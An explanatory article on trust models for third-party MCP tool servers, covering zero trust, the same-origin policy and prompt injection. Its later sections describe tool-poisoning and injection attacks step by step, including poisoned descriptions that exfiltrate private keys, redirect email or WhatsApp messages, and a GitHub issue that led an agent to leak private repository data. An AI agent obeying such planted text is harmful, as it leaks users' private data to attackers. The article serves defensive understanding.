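# Trust models for third-party tool providers that feed content into AI agents

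## AI agents, outside tool servers and the idea of a trust model

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act. The model reads some text, requests an action, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. Most actions go through tools, which are functions the model can request by name, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or booking a flight. Some tools ship with the agent, but many come from tool servers, which are programs that supply both functions for the model to call and text for it to read. A third party often writes and runs these servers. The person or organisation responsible for a tool server is its provider.

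An ordinary program that fetches a weather report from another company treats the report as data. It displays the temperature, and a well-built program will not send an email because of the forecast's wording. A language model reads the forecast in the same stream of text as the user's request, so the wording can change what the model does next. A provider can therefore influence an agent's actions as well as its information, and someone has to decide how far to rely on each provider, and for what.

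### From chatbot plugins to a common protocol

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could use outside services through plugins. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) described these as tools designed for language models that let them fetch current information, run computations or use third-party services. Only a small group got access at first. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI said the rollout was slow because plugins created new security risks, including wider options for malicious actors.

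In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. With a shared protocol, a provider could write one server that many different agents could use. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded under the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

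The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. It drops the opening handshake and sessions, so each request carries everything the server needs to process it. It also puts the tool's name where a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tool servers, can read it without opening the message, and it tightens the rules on authorization. The project's July 2026 release post puts downloads of the main software kits for building clients and servers at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, puts them at over 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. It also counts over 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's model Claude, up from about 75 the previous December. Downloads include repeated automatic ones, so they are a better guide to growth than to the number of people or servers involved.

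### A weather request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a coat. The application the user has open is the host. It runs the model, connects it to tool servers and can enforce rules on what passes between them. The host creates a component called a client for each server to hold the connection. A server may run on the user's machine or on the provider's computers, and it usually relies on other services. A weather server, for instance, probably gets its readings from a forecasting service the user has never heard of.

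Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example of this kind of exchange, and the protocol's current documentation updates it for the July 2026 version. The steps are as follows.

1. The client may ask the server which protocol versions and features it supports. This step is now optional.
2. The client asks for the server's tools and gets back a list. One entry has the name `weather_current`, a title for display, a one-line description of what the tool does, and an input format: a location, which every call must include, and a choice of units, which it may leave out.
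3. The host merges this list with the lists from all the other connected servers and makes the whole available to the model. The weather tool's description now sits in the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The user's question is in there too, and so perhaps are the descriptions of some mail and calendar tools.
4. The model picks the weather tool and fills in the arguments: San Francisco, imperial units. So far this is only text. The host intercepts it, may ask the user for approval, and sends it through the right client.
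5. The server runs the function and answers that it is 68°F and partly cloudy, with a light west wind and 65% humidity. The host adds this result to the context, and the model reads it and tells the user that a light jacket will do.

The host has the most duties. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it responsible for connection permissions, user consent, security policy and merging context from different servers. One of the protocol's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The weather server in the example receives a city and a unit of measurement, but no information about the user's mail.

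That principle limits the data sent to a server much more than the text the server sends back. Although the servers are isolated from one another as programs, steps 3 and 5 put all their text into one shared context, where a sentence from the weather provider can affect how the model uses the mail tools.

### The channels by which a server supplies text

The weather example uses two channels, descriptions and results. MCP has several more, which differ in who or what adds the text to the model's context.

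| Channel | What the server supplies | What brings it into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Names, explanations and input formats | The host, before any call |
| Tool results | Text, images, audio, links, error messages | The model's decision to call a tool |
| Resources | Files, database records, calendar entries | The host application, or the user's selection |
| Prompt templates | Ready-made messages for a common task | The user, for instance by a menu command |
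| Server instructions | General guidance on using the server | The host, if it supports them |
| Interface pages | Forms, charts and other interactive displays | The page itself, as the user works with it |

Prompt templates reach the model only when a user picks one, but tool descriptions reach it without the user asking, and the model may read them even for tools it never calls. Error messages are easy to overlook, but they also carry text from the provider, which the model uses to decide what to do next. Under the Model Context Protocol tools specification, clients should pass errors from a failed tool to the model so that it can correct its request and try again.

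Servers can supply instructions for the model, and some hosts place these in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation. In a test described in a Model Context Protocol post of November 2025, a contributor ran 40 code-review sessions using the server of GitHub, the code-hosting site. Half of the sessions included a short server instruction recommending three steps for submitting a review. GPT-5 Mini followed the steps in 8 of 10 sessions with the instruction and 2 of 10 without it, while Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in 9 of 10 with it and 10 of 10 without. Ten sessions per condition is very few, and newer models have since replaced both of these. Everything in the test was benign, but a sentence or two of server text apparently changed how one of the models worked.

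Interface pages are the newest channel in the table. A tool can point to a small web page, which the host fetches and shows inside the conversation. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of January 2026, the host confines the page to a sandboxed frame with restricted permissions, but the page can still call the server's tools, send follow-up messages, or "quietly update the model's context for later". The sandbox protects the host from the page's code but does not block text that the page adds to the context. Hosts can log that text and require approval for tool calls that the page starts.

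Some of this influence is intended. The Model Context Protocol guide to server concepts gives an example in which a user picks a travel server's "Plan a vacation" template. The template leads the model to check the forecast with a second provider's weather tool, then add the trip to the calendar and send a confirmation email through a third server. People connect these servers so that one provider's text can steer the use of other providers' tools. A host that blocked all such steering would be safer, but users would lose much of what they install servers for.

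### Trust models

A trust model states which parties a system relies on, for what, on what evidence, and what happens if the reliance is misplaced. In a trust model for the weather server, the host might rely on the provider only for weather readings, based on a review of the server's code. If that reliance is misplaced, the worst outcome is a wrong forecast, because the host asks the user before the agent sends any mail. Without that rule, the worst outcome would be a leaked mailbox, even with the same provider and the same evidence.

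Researchers who design defences usually state their trust model. In *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues trust the user and distrust all external context providers, because these operate outside the user's control. They call the agent "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not set out to violate the user's goals but may mistake planted text for an instruction. They write the agent's decision as *y = F(q, C)*, where *q* is the user's request and *C* is the context from outside. The attacker fully controls some of the sources that supply *C*, including their descriptions and results, but has no control over the user or the model. The notation separates *q* from *C*, but the agent is vulnerable because the model receives both as natural language in a single context.

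According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, hosts must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, and should treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The maintainers add that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, and the rule does not define what makes a server trusted. The problem came up when they designed annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" that a server attaches to its own tools. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a label it could not trust. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint and let each client choose how much weight to give it.

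The Model Context Protocol post of March 2026 on annotations reports that most clients treat any installed server as trusted and draw no further distinctions. This is also a trust model, though an unwritten one. The client relies on the provider for everything the server does because a user once chose to install it.

Prompt injection is text from a source without authority that a model follows as if it were an instruction. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a harmless file, but an attacker has planted text in an outside resource that leads the agent to open the user's private login key instead. When the planted text is in a tool description, the attack is called tool poisoning.

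A confused deputy is a program that a less trusted party leads into misusing authority it holds for someone else. The security researcher Johann Rehberger gave an early demonstration with ChatGPT plugins, which the software developer Simon Willison (2023) described on his blog. A plugin for reading web pages fetched a page containing an injection, which caused the user's private data to leak. The page's author had no access to that data, but the user had given ChatGPT access, and ChatGPT used it on the page author's behalf. Injection and the confused deputy problem overlap but are not equivalent, since an injection into an agent that holds no authority and no private data can do little more than produce a false answer.

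### Dishonest, compromised and relaying providers

Hostile text can reach an agent from a provider in three different situations, and they call for different evidence.

In the simplest case, a dishonest provider builds the server to do harm. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guidance document of May 2026, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already used a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the agent into exposing the user's messages without notice or approval. To hide this, the server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. It needed no WhatsApp access of its own because the agent already had it. A dishonest provider can also label a tool read-only and have it delete files.

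An attacker can also gain control of an honest provider's server by taking over an account, machine or piece of software that it depends on. The provider's identity and good record are still genuine, but they no longer indicate who is writing the text. The damage depends on what access the user granted. The NSA describes GitHub's server as receiving blanket access to act for the user in both private and public code, so that a malicious or compromised tool could read private material and publish it.

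The third provider is honest and keeps full control of the server, but passes on hostile text that somebody else wrote. Rehberger's web-reading plugin did this, as did an ordinary calendar server in an attack that the March 2026 post describes. Researchers put the hostile text in the description of a calendar event and combined the server with a tool for running code. A more reputable calendar provider would not help, because any calendar server that works properly will return the event as written.

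Careful inspection of a provider can expose dishonesty, or a takeover that has already happened. It cannot reveal a hostile calendar invitation that arrives next week. To assess that risk, it helps to know who can write to the services behind the server. A weather server that draws on one forecasting agency carries text from few outsiders, while a mail server carries text from anyone who knows the user's address.

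The host cannot easily distinguish the three situations by their messages, because in each case the messages arrive from the expected server over the expected connection. The NSA advises organisations never to trust output implicitly, even from components they have already vetted. MCP has an annotation for whether a tool deals with outside parties, and the specification treats a tool without the annotation as one that does. But the provider sets the annotation, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious default.

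## What inside and outside boundaries settle, and what they leave open

Network security had two established trust models before language models were connected to outside servers. A perimeter model trusts what is inside a boundary and checks what crosses it. Zero trust evaluates every request, regardless of where the requester is or whether it was admitted before. Both are useful for tool servers. For example, they can establish which server is at the far end of a connection and which accounts it can reach, but they establish much less about the text it sends back.

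### From the perimeter to zero trust

The usual example of a perimeter is a company firewall. Traffic from the internet has to pass through it, but a machine on the office network can reach many others there without further checks. Most MCP clients work similarly when they treat any installed server as trusted, because they check only at installation.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons for moving away from perimeters. Organisations now have remote staff, cloud services and personal devices, so no single perimeter encloses everything they need to protect. And an attacker who gets past the perimeter can move between internal machines with little to stop them. The Jericho Forum had publicised similar worries in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust"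 while at the research firm Forrester.

NIST defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request, on a network that its owner regards as already compromised. Each decision should grant only the access the task needs, a principle called least privilege. The stated goal is to prevent unauthorized access to data and services, with controls as fine-grained as possible. Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they describe as ideals that few systems will meet in full. The right-hand column below applies them to an agent that uses outside tool servers.

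| NIST tenet | For an agent with outside tool servers |
|---|---|
| All data sources and computing services are resources | The mailbox, the files and the tool server itself all need rules |
| All communication is secure, wherever it takes place | The host authenticates and encrypts the connection, even on an office network |
| Access is per session, with least privilege | Permission to use the calendar does not extend to the mailbox |
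| Policy is dynamic and uses several attributes | The host may let the agent read events but ask the user before it invites outsiders |
| The organisation monitors the security of its assets | It can inspect servers it runs, but sees little of a provider's own machines |
| Authentication and authorization come before access, and recur | The host or gateway checks again at later calls, as well as at installation |
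| The organisation collects information and uses it to improve | The host logs calls and results |

The tenets cover work inside an organisation or with its partners, but not anonymous public services, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. A company faces a similar limit with a public tool server. It can decide what its agent sends to a weather provider, for example, but without a contract it has no say in how the provider hires staff or patches its machines.

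### Who decides and who enforces

In a zero trust system, the policy decision point decides whether a request may go ahead, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Within the decision point, a policy engine makes and logs the decision, using a trust algorithm that can take into account identity, device state, past behaviour and other signals. A policy administrator then instructs the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

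Suppose an assistant requests access to a user's calendar through an outside server. In NIST's terms, the subject (the party requesting access) is the user, host and device together, and the resource is the calendar. The host or a gateway is the enforcement point because every tool call passes through it, and the rules it checks serve as the decision point.

The model proposes tool calls but should have no part in approving them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user of a computer. An operating system has to keep its protections working even if a user falls for a phishing email, and the paper argues that the software around a model should do the same even if somebody has manipulated the model.

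The calendar server can also be a subject. If a different company stores the events, the server presents a token to that company, which decides what the server may read. A zero trust policy would limit the token to one user's calendar and recheck it at each request.

These checks prevent damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide from six agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical support agent with a third-party scheduling component. The organisation grants the component broad access at start-up and stores the decision. An attacker later takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on the stored approval, so the attacker can reach account-management functions that should need a fresh check every time. Narrower access and a new decision for each request would have made the same takeover much less damaging.

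### Why an access decision does not settle what the text may do

The limits of both models for tool servers follow from a short argument.

1. Both models mainly decide who may reach a resource.
2. A tool server is a resource, but it is also a source of text that the model reads before choosing its next action.
3. Proof of the server's identity does not establish that its text is true, or that the agent should obey it.
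4. The context mixes this text with the user's request and with text from every other server.
5. A boundary that the host enforces on the network therefore does not automatically exist inside the context.

The first step includes the word "mainly" because NIST's policy can also take account of behaviour, including departures from a subject's usual pattern. Zero trust is therefore more than an identity check, but it still produces only permission or refusal. This is true even when AI agents make the decision. In *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026), separate agents check identity, check certificates and look for threats, and a central agent combines their findings to allow or deny access. The system judged requests with 95% accuracy.

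The access decision also protects the tool server rather than the agent. It stops an agent that has no right to read the calendar from doing so, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, which enters the agent through the calendar's reply. A valid certificate shows that the reply came from the right server and that nobody altered it on the way, but the reply can still contain a hostile invitation.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents on scientific supercomputers. The paper calls existing zero trust systems' focus on who is requesting access "necessary but insufficient" and says that defenders' tools do not check intent. In its main threat, an attacker hides instructions in a shared data file, and an agent authorized to read the file follows them. The agent's login is valid, and file permissions let it do everything the user could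 do. The traffic to the model is encrypted and on the approved list, so a network monitor cannot easily tell that it now contains stolen data.

A model's context has no equivalent of a network boundary. NIST's components exchange decisions on a control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries application data. According to *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), agents that browse the web lose this separation because the model receives both instructions and outside content as tokens, the small units of text it works with, and processes them together. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in December 2025 that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt", as quoted in TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*.

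NIST uses an airport to illustrate the general problem. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix freely at the gates, where everyone is trusted to the level of that checkpoint. NIST calls this area an implicit trust zone and advises making it as small as possible, because an enforcement point cannot apply further rules to traffic that has already passed it. An agent's context is also an implicit trust zone. The host can inspect a calendar result before it enters the context, but afterwards the result sits beside the user's request and the descriptions of the mail tools.

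Moving the checkpoint closer to the server would not divide the context. Pirch and colleagues compare the problem with a chain of ordinary programs, each passing its output to the next. The operating system gives every program its own memory, so a later program sees only what an earlier one deliberately hands over. In all four agents they studied, by contrast, tools called one after another shared a single context, and none of the agents had a policy for isolating them. Pirch and colleagues think isolation is feasible, for instance by giving each call a fresh context with only the data it needs. So the fifth step of the argument describes how people have built agents so far, and the word "automatically" in that step leaves room for other designs.

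Enforcement outside the context can still block an action after content has influenced the model. If a calendar entry leads the model to try to send an email, the model has to request the mail tool, and the host can refuse. But if the user has already permitted the agent to send mail, a rule that checks only the subject and the resource will allow the request, because both are the same as in a legitimate one. To tell the two apart, the host would need to know what prompted the request.

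### The comparison with web browsers

Web browsers faced an earlier version of this problem. People open a bank's site and an unfamiliar blog side by side, and both send code that runs on the user's machine. Browsers keep them apart with the same-origin policy. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, set it out, the origin of a page *w* has three parts:

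*o(w) = (scheme, host name, port number)*

A browser lets a script on one page read another page's data only if both pages have the same origin. An origin consists of the scheme (the first part of the address, such as http or https), the host, and the port number, which identifies a channel on the server. Two pages on one host therefore have different origins if one uses http and the other https. The check works because the browser labels both the script and the data with an origin, and the text of a page cannot change the label. Many browsers also run sites in separate processes, so the operating system helps enforce the separation.

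An agent that browses on the user's behalf can move data between sites without violating the same-origin policy. No script crosses an origin when the agent reads the bank's page, keeps the text in its history, and later types some of it into the blog's comment box. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) quotes the browser company Brave, which calls the policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions in page content.

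Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. In their main test, the user first asked the agent to do a task on a page with private information, such as an airline account. The user then asked it to do a harmless task on a page from a different origin, where the attacker had placed instructions to reveal that information. The team tried 50 combinations of page types with five agentic browsers and six models, and counted a violation only when the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page.

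The rates varied widely with the kind of page. Hand-written attacks on the open-source browser BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 led to violations in 3% to 42% of runs on imitation Reddit pages and 81% to 100% on imitation Google Forms. The attacker controlled the whole page in the Google Forms setting, much as a dishonest provider controls a tool server. But forms are also meant for entering information, so control may not explain the whole difference. ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, but the researchers had to run the commercial browsers by hand and did only three runs per combination.

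When the researchers removed the planted instructions and had the agent visit the two pages in turn, they saw no violations, even though the shared history contained private data. Violations did occur without an attacker when one page displayed the other inside a frame and the user asked for a summary of everything visible. In that setup, the agent copied the framed page's data in every run. The user never asked it to move data between sites, though it was arguably just following the request for a summary.

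The comparison suggests that a host needs to track origins inside the agent, where the browser's labels currently stop. It does not suggest that hosts should copy the browser rule unchanged. People connect mail and calendar servers so that an agent can move a meeting from one to the other, which a strict ban on cross-origin transfers would prevent. Wang and colleagues allow such uses by counting a transfer as a violation only if the user has not authorised it.

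A web origin can also be too coarse to establish trust in a particular tool, even when the page's address is right. Under WebMCP, a proposed web standard, pages can offer tools to an agent. Lee and Chang (2026) argue in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that the same-origin policy gives too little assurance about where such a tool came from and what happens to it over its lifetime.

### Four kinds of reliance

"Is this server trusted?" is hard to answer because the host relies on a provider for several separate things. The table shows four of them for a calendar server.

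| Reliance on | What the host assumes | What can support the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Replies come from the provider the user chose | Certificates and signatures |
| Correct data | Events and free times match the user's real commitments | A second source, or the user's own check |
| Authority to instruct | Text from the server may direct what the agent does | A grant from the user or the host |
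| Handling of data received | The provider stores and uses what the agent sends as agreed | Contracts, audits, and sending less |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find an hour on Thursday and book a call with a colleague. The host connects to the calendar server and verifies its certificate, so an impostor on the network cannot answer in its place. This check settles most of the identity question, but it does not help a user who installed the wrong server. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones.

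The server reports that two o'clock is free, but the user has a dentist's appointment then that has not yet synchronised from a phone. The assistant books the call, and the user misses one or the other. Verifying the server's identity could not have revealed the mistake, and a deliberately false report would have looked the same to the host. Comparing the calendar with the user's email might catch the error, but a calendar is often the only record of an appointment.

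The server also returns an invitation from a stranger, who has used the description to ask any assistant reading it to reply with the user's schedule for the week. The server is genuine and has returned the event exactly as the stranger wrote it. Harm occurs only if the agent treats the description as an instruction. Making the server more accurate or improving its certificates would not prevent that, because the problem is that the user never gave the stranger authority to instruct the agent.

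However, the provider needs some authority to instruct the agent. The calendar tool's description may require times in a particular format, and the call will fail if the agent doesn't comply. A sensible rule would let the provider give instructions about how to call its own tools, but not about the mail tools or the user's aims. Hosts find this limit hard to enforce because both kinds of instruction arrive as ordinary prose.

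To book the call, the assistant sends a title, the colleague's address and perhaps a few lines about the purpose. If it has just read an email about the user's health, some of that information may end up in the event. Encryption protects the text until it reaches the provider, but afterwards the host has no technical control over who reads it or how long the provider keeps it. The host can best limit this exposure by sending only what the server needs. The agencies' guide mentions a related mistake, a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's.

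One of the four kinds of trust can be justified when another is not. A provider may be honest about its identity but careless with the data it receives. A hobbyist's server running on the user's own machine might come from an unidentified developer and still be safe for private data if the host blocks its network access.

### Treating every server as untrusted

One reply is to stop grading providers and treat them all as untrusted. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, takes roughly this position. It defines a trusted computing base, the components whose failure would undermine the whole system's security. These include the model, the system prompt, the software that runs and confines tools, and the store of passwords and keys. Tool outputs are outside this base, and every stage of the system has to handle them defensively. Operators should assume that the model may follow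 any malicious instruction that reaches it.

This works well as a rule about authority. It applies equally to dishonest providers, compromised ones and honest ones that relay someone else's text, so the host does not need to work out which kind it has. It is also a good guide to sharing data, since a host that distrusts a provider will send it less.

An agent that uses a calendar has to rely on the calendar's facts. For example, it relies on the calendar server when it books two o'clock because the server lists that time as free. A false fact can also change what the agent does without giving it an instruction. If the server falsely lists all of Thursday as full, the agent will move a call to Friday, and a filter that searches for commands won't detect the problem because the listing contains none.

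The blanket rule also doesn't help when sources disagree. Suppose the user's work calendar shows Thursday afternoon as free and the family calendar shows a school meeting. If the assistant treats both simply as untrusted, it has no basis for preferring one. It has to judge further, perhaps that the family calendar is the better source for school meetings, and that means relying on the provider for correct data.

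Some sentences are hard to assign to either side. "Please confirm by Wednesday" in an invitation is both a report of what the organiser wants and a request to act. A user who said "deal with my invitations" may expect the assistant to confirm, while a user who only asked for a free hour does not. The wording is the same in both cases, so the host can decide how to treat it only from the user's request.

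A more careful version of the reply would give no server authority over the agent's aims, use a server's facts unchecked where an error would do little harm, and check them otherwise. The assistant could make the booking provisional, or show the user the proposed time before inviting anyone. Similarly, the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a complete fix. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may not suit its purpose.

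### What the protocol and the agencies advise

MCP's maintainers say it cannot enforce its own security principles. This is because a protocol can fix the form of a message but does not control how the host arranges the context or how the model interprets it. According to the security company Akamai, the July 2026 version removes several older weaknesses, including session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but leaves critical security boundaries entirely to developers. Akamai sells protection against such problems, but it agrees with the maintainers about who is responsible.

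On 30 April 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises those developers on what to build. The NSA (2026) release announcing it lists five groups of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Tool servers come up mainly under structure. The agencies warn that a two-way connection lets a tool send "potentially arbitrary instructions" back to the model.

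Much of the guide's advice is zero trust in NIST's sense. It recommends a central policy decision point for each request, fresh proof of identity before every privileged call, and an approved list of tools and versions. Beyond access control, it recommends that organisations check tool responses for malicious instructions and confirm critical facts against more than one source. Confirming facts this way is among the few measures in the guide that directly address whether data is correct.

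The agencies also say that agents should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions. If the model does this, the judgment rests with the component that an attacker is trying to mislead. *What It Is, Not What It Says* argues that oversight has to happen outside the model, in code that page content cannot manipulate. The agencies' guide takes that approach to human approval, saying that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's consent. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

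The NSA guidance of May 2026 covers MCP itself and starts from the criticism that the protocol spread faster than its security model developed. Many implementations omit authentication, and those that include it often don't separate permission to read from permission to delete. After a user approves a server, it can often gain new capabilities without further approval.

The NSA's main architectural advice is to place agents, plugins, models and users in different trust zones, each with its own assumptions and controls. It suggests matching the zones to the sensitivity of the data. An organisation can group tools that handle public data, such as the weather, while separating and controlling those that handle health or financial records. For private data, the NSA prefers a local server.

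The zones' effectiveness depends on where the contexts begin and end. If one agent handles public weather data and another handles medical records, the weather provider's text stays out of the context containing the records unless one agent passes its output to the other. If a single agent uses both servers, text from both enters the same context, however carefully the organisation has divided its network.

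The NSA's rule is to treat each component's output as untrusted input to the next stage. Before passing a result on, software should check its length, search it for forbidden terms and signs of injection, and apply any rules specific to the application. The agency acknowledges that security proxies able to interpret MCP traffic are at an early stage and offer only partial protection.

The remaining measures are more conventional:

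- Organisations should validate the inputs to each tool call and run tools in sandboxes with minimal permissions.
- Messages should carry signatures and expiry times, so that nobody can alter them or replay old ones.
- An outgoing filter should restrict which outside addresses the system can contact.
- Logs should record every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.
- Security teams should keep an inventory of their servers, patch them, and scan the network for any that nobody approved.

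Signatures strengthen the evidence of who sent a message and show that it is intact. The outgoing filter and the sandbox limit what a provider can obtain or damage. None of these measures establishes whether an intact, properly signed calendar entry is accurate, so the organisation still needs to check it against another source or with a person who knows.

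## How a provider's text can redirect an agent

In spring 2025, security researchers used text from tool servers to redirect popular agents. Some of the text was in tool descriptions, including one that changed how an agent used another server's tools. Some was in results that a non-malicious server passed on from a stranger. Two larger studies have since measured how often poisoned tools succeed, and the rates differ greatly between models.

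### Why models confuse instructions with data

Developers train language models to follow written instructions, and the models can follow them in text from any source. The tokens a model receives include markers that show whether each message came from the application, the user or a tool. The model learns what these markers mean from examples, so it tends to treat messages accordingly, but no fixed rule stops it from following an instruction marked as coming from a source it should not obey.

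The wording of a sentence is also a poor guide to whether it is malicious, because honest descriptions contain instructions. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. The scanner wrongly flagged nine, six of which only pointed the model to a neighbouring tool. A model has to follow such instructions to use the tools properly.

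Shaikh and Montaruli argue that a model cannot distinguish a user's instruction from an identically built one in a tool description unless something outside the text identifies its author, and MCP supplies no such label. This explanation is incomplete, since the best models in their tests resisted almost every attack. However, those models often cited the suspicious description when they refused, so they probably recognised an odd request rather than an unauthorised author. An injection that asks for something ordinary, such as a different meeting time, would be harder to catch that way.

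### Instructions inside a tool description

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the Swiss security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers wrote a server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool's description also directed the model to read private files and pass their contents along with the numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a configuration file and the user's private login key and sent both to the server.

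Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed a short summary of the tool and hid most of the input, including the key. The user could have intervened at installation or at the time of the call, but saw less of the tool's description and of the call's arguments than was available to the model. Clicking "approve" is therefore weak evidence that the user trusts what the provider wrote. Invariant Labs recommended that hosts show users the full description and mark the parts otherwise visible only to the model.

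### One server's description and another server's tools

Because a host merges the tool lists of all connected servers, a description can mention any tool, including one that belongs to somebody else.

Invariant Labs tested this by connecting Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The malicious server again offered a tool for adding numbers, but the tool's description gave a false rule for sending email. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address and did not mention the change. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool for the attack to work.

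A week later, the company repeated the idea in the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA's guidance recounts. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a malicious server that appeared to offer only a fact of the day, but whose description changed how the agent used the WhatsApp server's sending tool. When the user sent a message, the agent addressed it to the attacker's number and attached the user's chat history.

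The stolen data left through WhatsApp, over the trusted server's connection. The malicious server received nothing and did not need network access, so sandboxing it would not have helped. A log of tool calls would have shown only calls to the WhatsApp server. The user still had to confirm the message, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the chat history was outside the visible part of the text box.

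The WhatsApp case is a problem for any trust model that assesses providers one at a time. The provider of a daily-fact server gains influence over every other tool in the same context, but a person who installs it will probably judge the risk by what the tool does, which is almost nothing. The WhatsApp server's good record did not protect the user's messages, because their safety also depended on the least trustworthy server connected to the agent.

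### Hostile text from an honest server

On 9 April 2025, Invariant Labs added another WhatsApp experiment, in which the attacker did not need a malicious server, only the user's phone number. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts to the attacker.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) describes the best-known case of this kind, which involves GitHub's official server. The user had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could report a problem. A stranger filed a report containing an injection. When the user asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports in the public repository, the agent read the planted one and copied material from the private repositories into a proposed change to the public repository,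 where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

GitHub's server had no bug for the company to fix. It was authentic, returned the report accurately, and used only the access that the user had granted. Of the four kinds of reliance in the previous section, identity and data were sound, but authority failed. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send data out. GitHub's server supplied all three, so a policy of connecting only reputable providers would not have stopped the attack.

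By default, Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs pointed out that many users choose to always allow a tool and then stop watching. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a check that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys. This prevents a common and damaging kind of leak, but it would not have recognised the salary or the travel plans.

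Researchers disagree about whether models give more weight to descriptions or to results. Invariant Labs found the injected WhatsApp message slightly harder to get working than the poisoned description. It suggested that models may treat results as less privileged, and that results are less prominent in the context. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took attacks that an earlier benchmark had written for tool results and moved them into descriptions, where the success rate fell to almost zero. They attribute the drop to results being more prominent, since a result is the newest text in the context and a description is one entry in a long list.

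Neither finding is conclusive. Invariant Labs reports one set-up, and the comparison in *MCPTox* covers a single model, with its reasoning mode on and off, using attacks not designed for descriptions. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) concludes more cautiously from the MCPTox results that the weight of each channel depends on the model. If so, a host that swaps models cannot assume that the same channel will remain safer.

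### How often servers carry poisoned descriptions

The 2025 demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible, but the researchers attacked accounts they had set up themselves. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a combination of automated scans on 1,899 open-source servers to estimate how common poisoned tools are. It reported tool poisoning in about 5.5% of them and ordinary software vulnerabilities in 7.2%.

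The 5.5% figure counts servers with suspicious text, not dishonest providers. A scan cannot determine why somebody wrote a sentence or whether a model would obey it. False alarms also matter a great deal when the reported rate is this low. The simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tried flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, or about 7%, and most servers have several descriptions. Hasan and colleagues used different tools, but a scanner with that error rate would report poisoning in at least 5.5% of servers even if all of them were honest.

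The sample could also understate the problem, because dishonest providers have good reason not to publish code that others can inspect. A one-day scan also misses servers that turn hostile later, and it does not measure the risk from honest servers that relay other people's text. The figure is useful mainly as a rough estimate of the share of open-source servers that deserve a closer look.

### How often the attacks succeed

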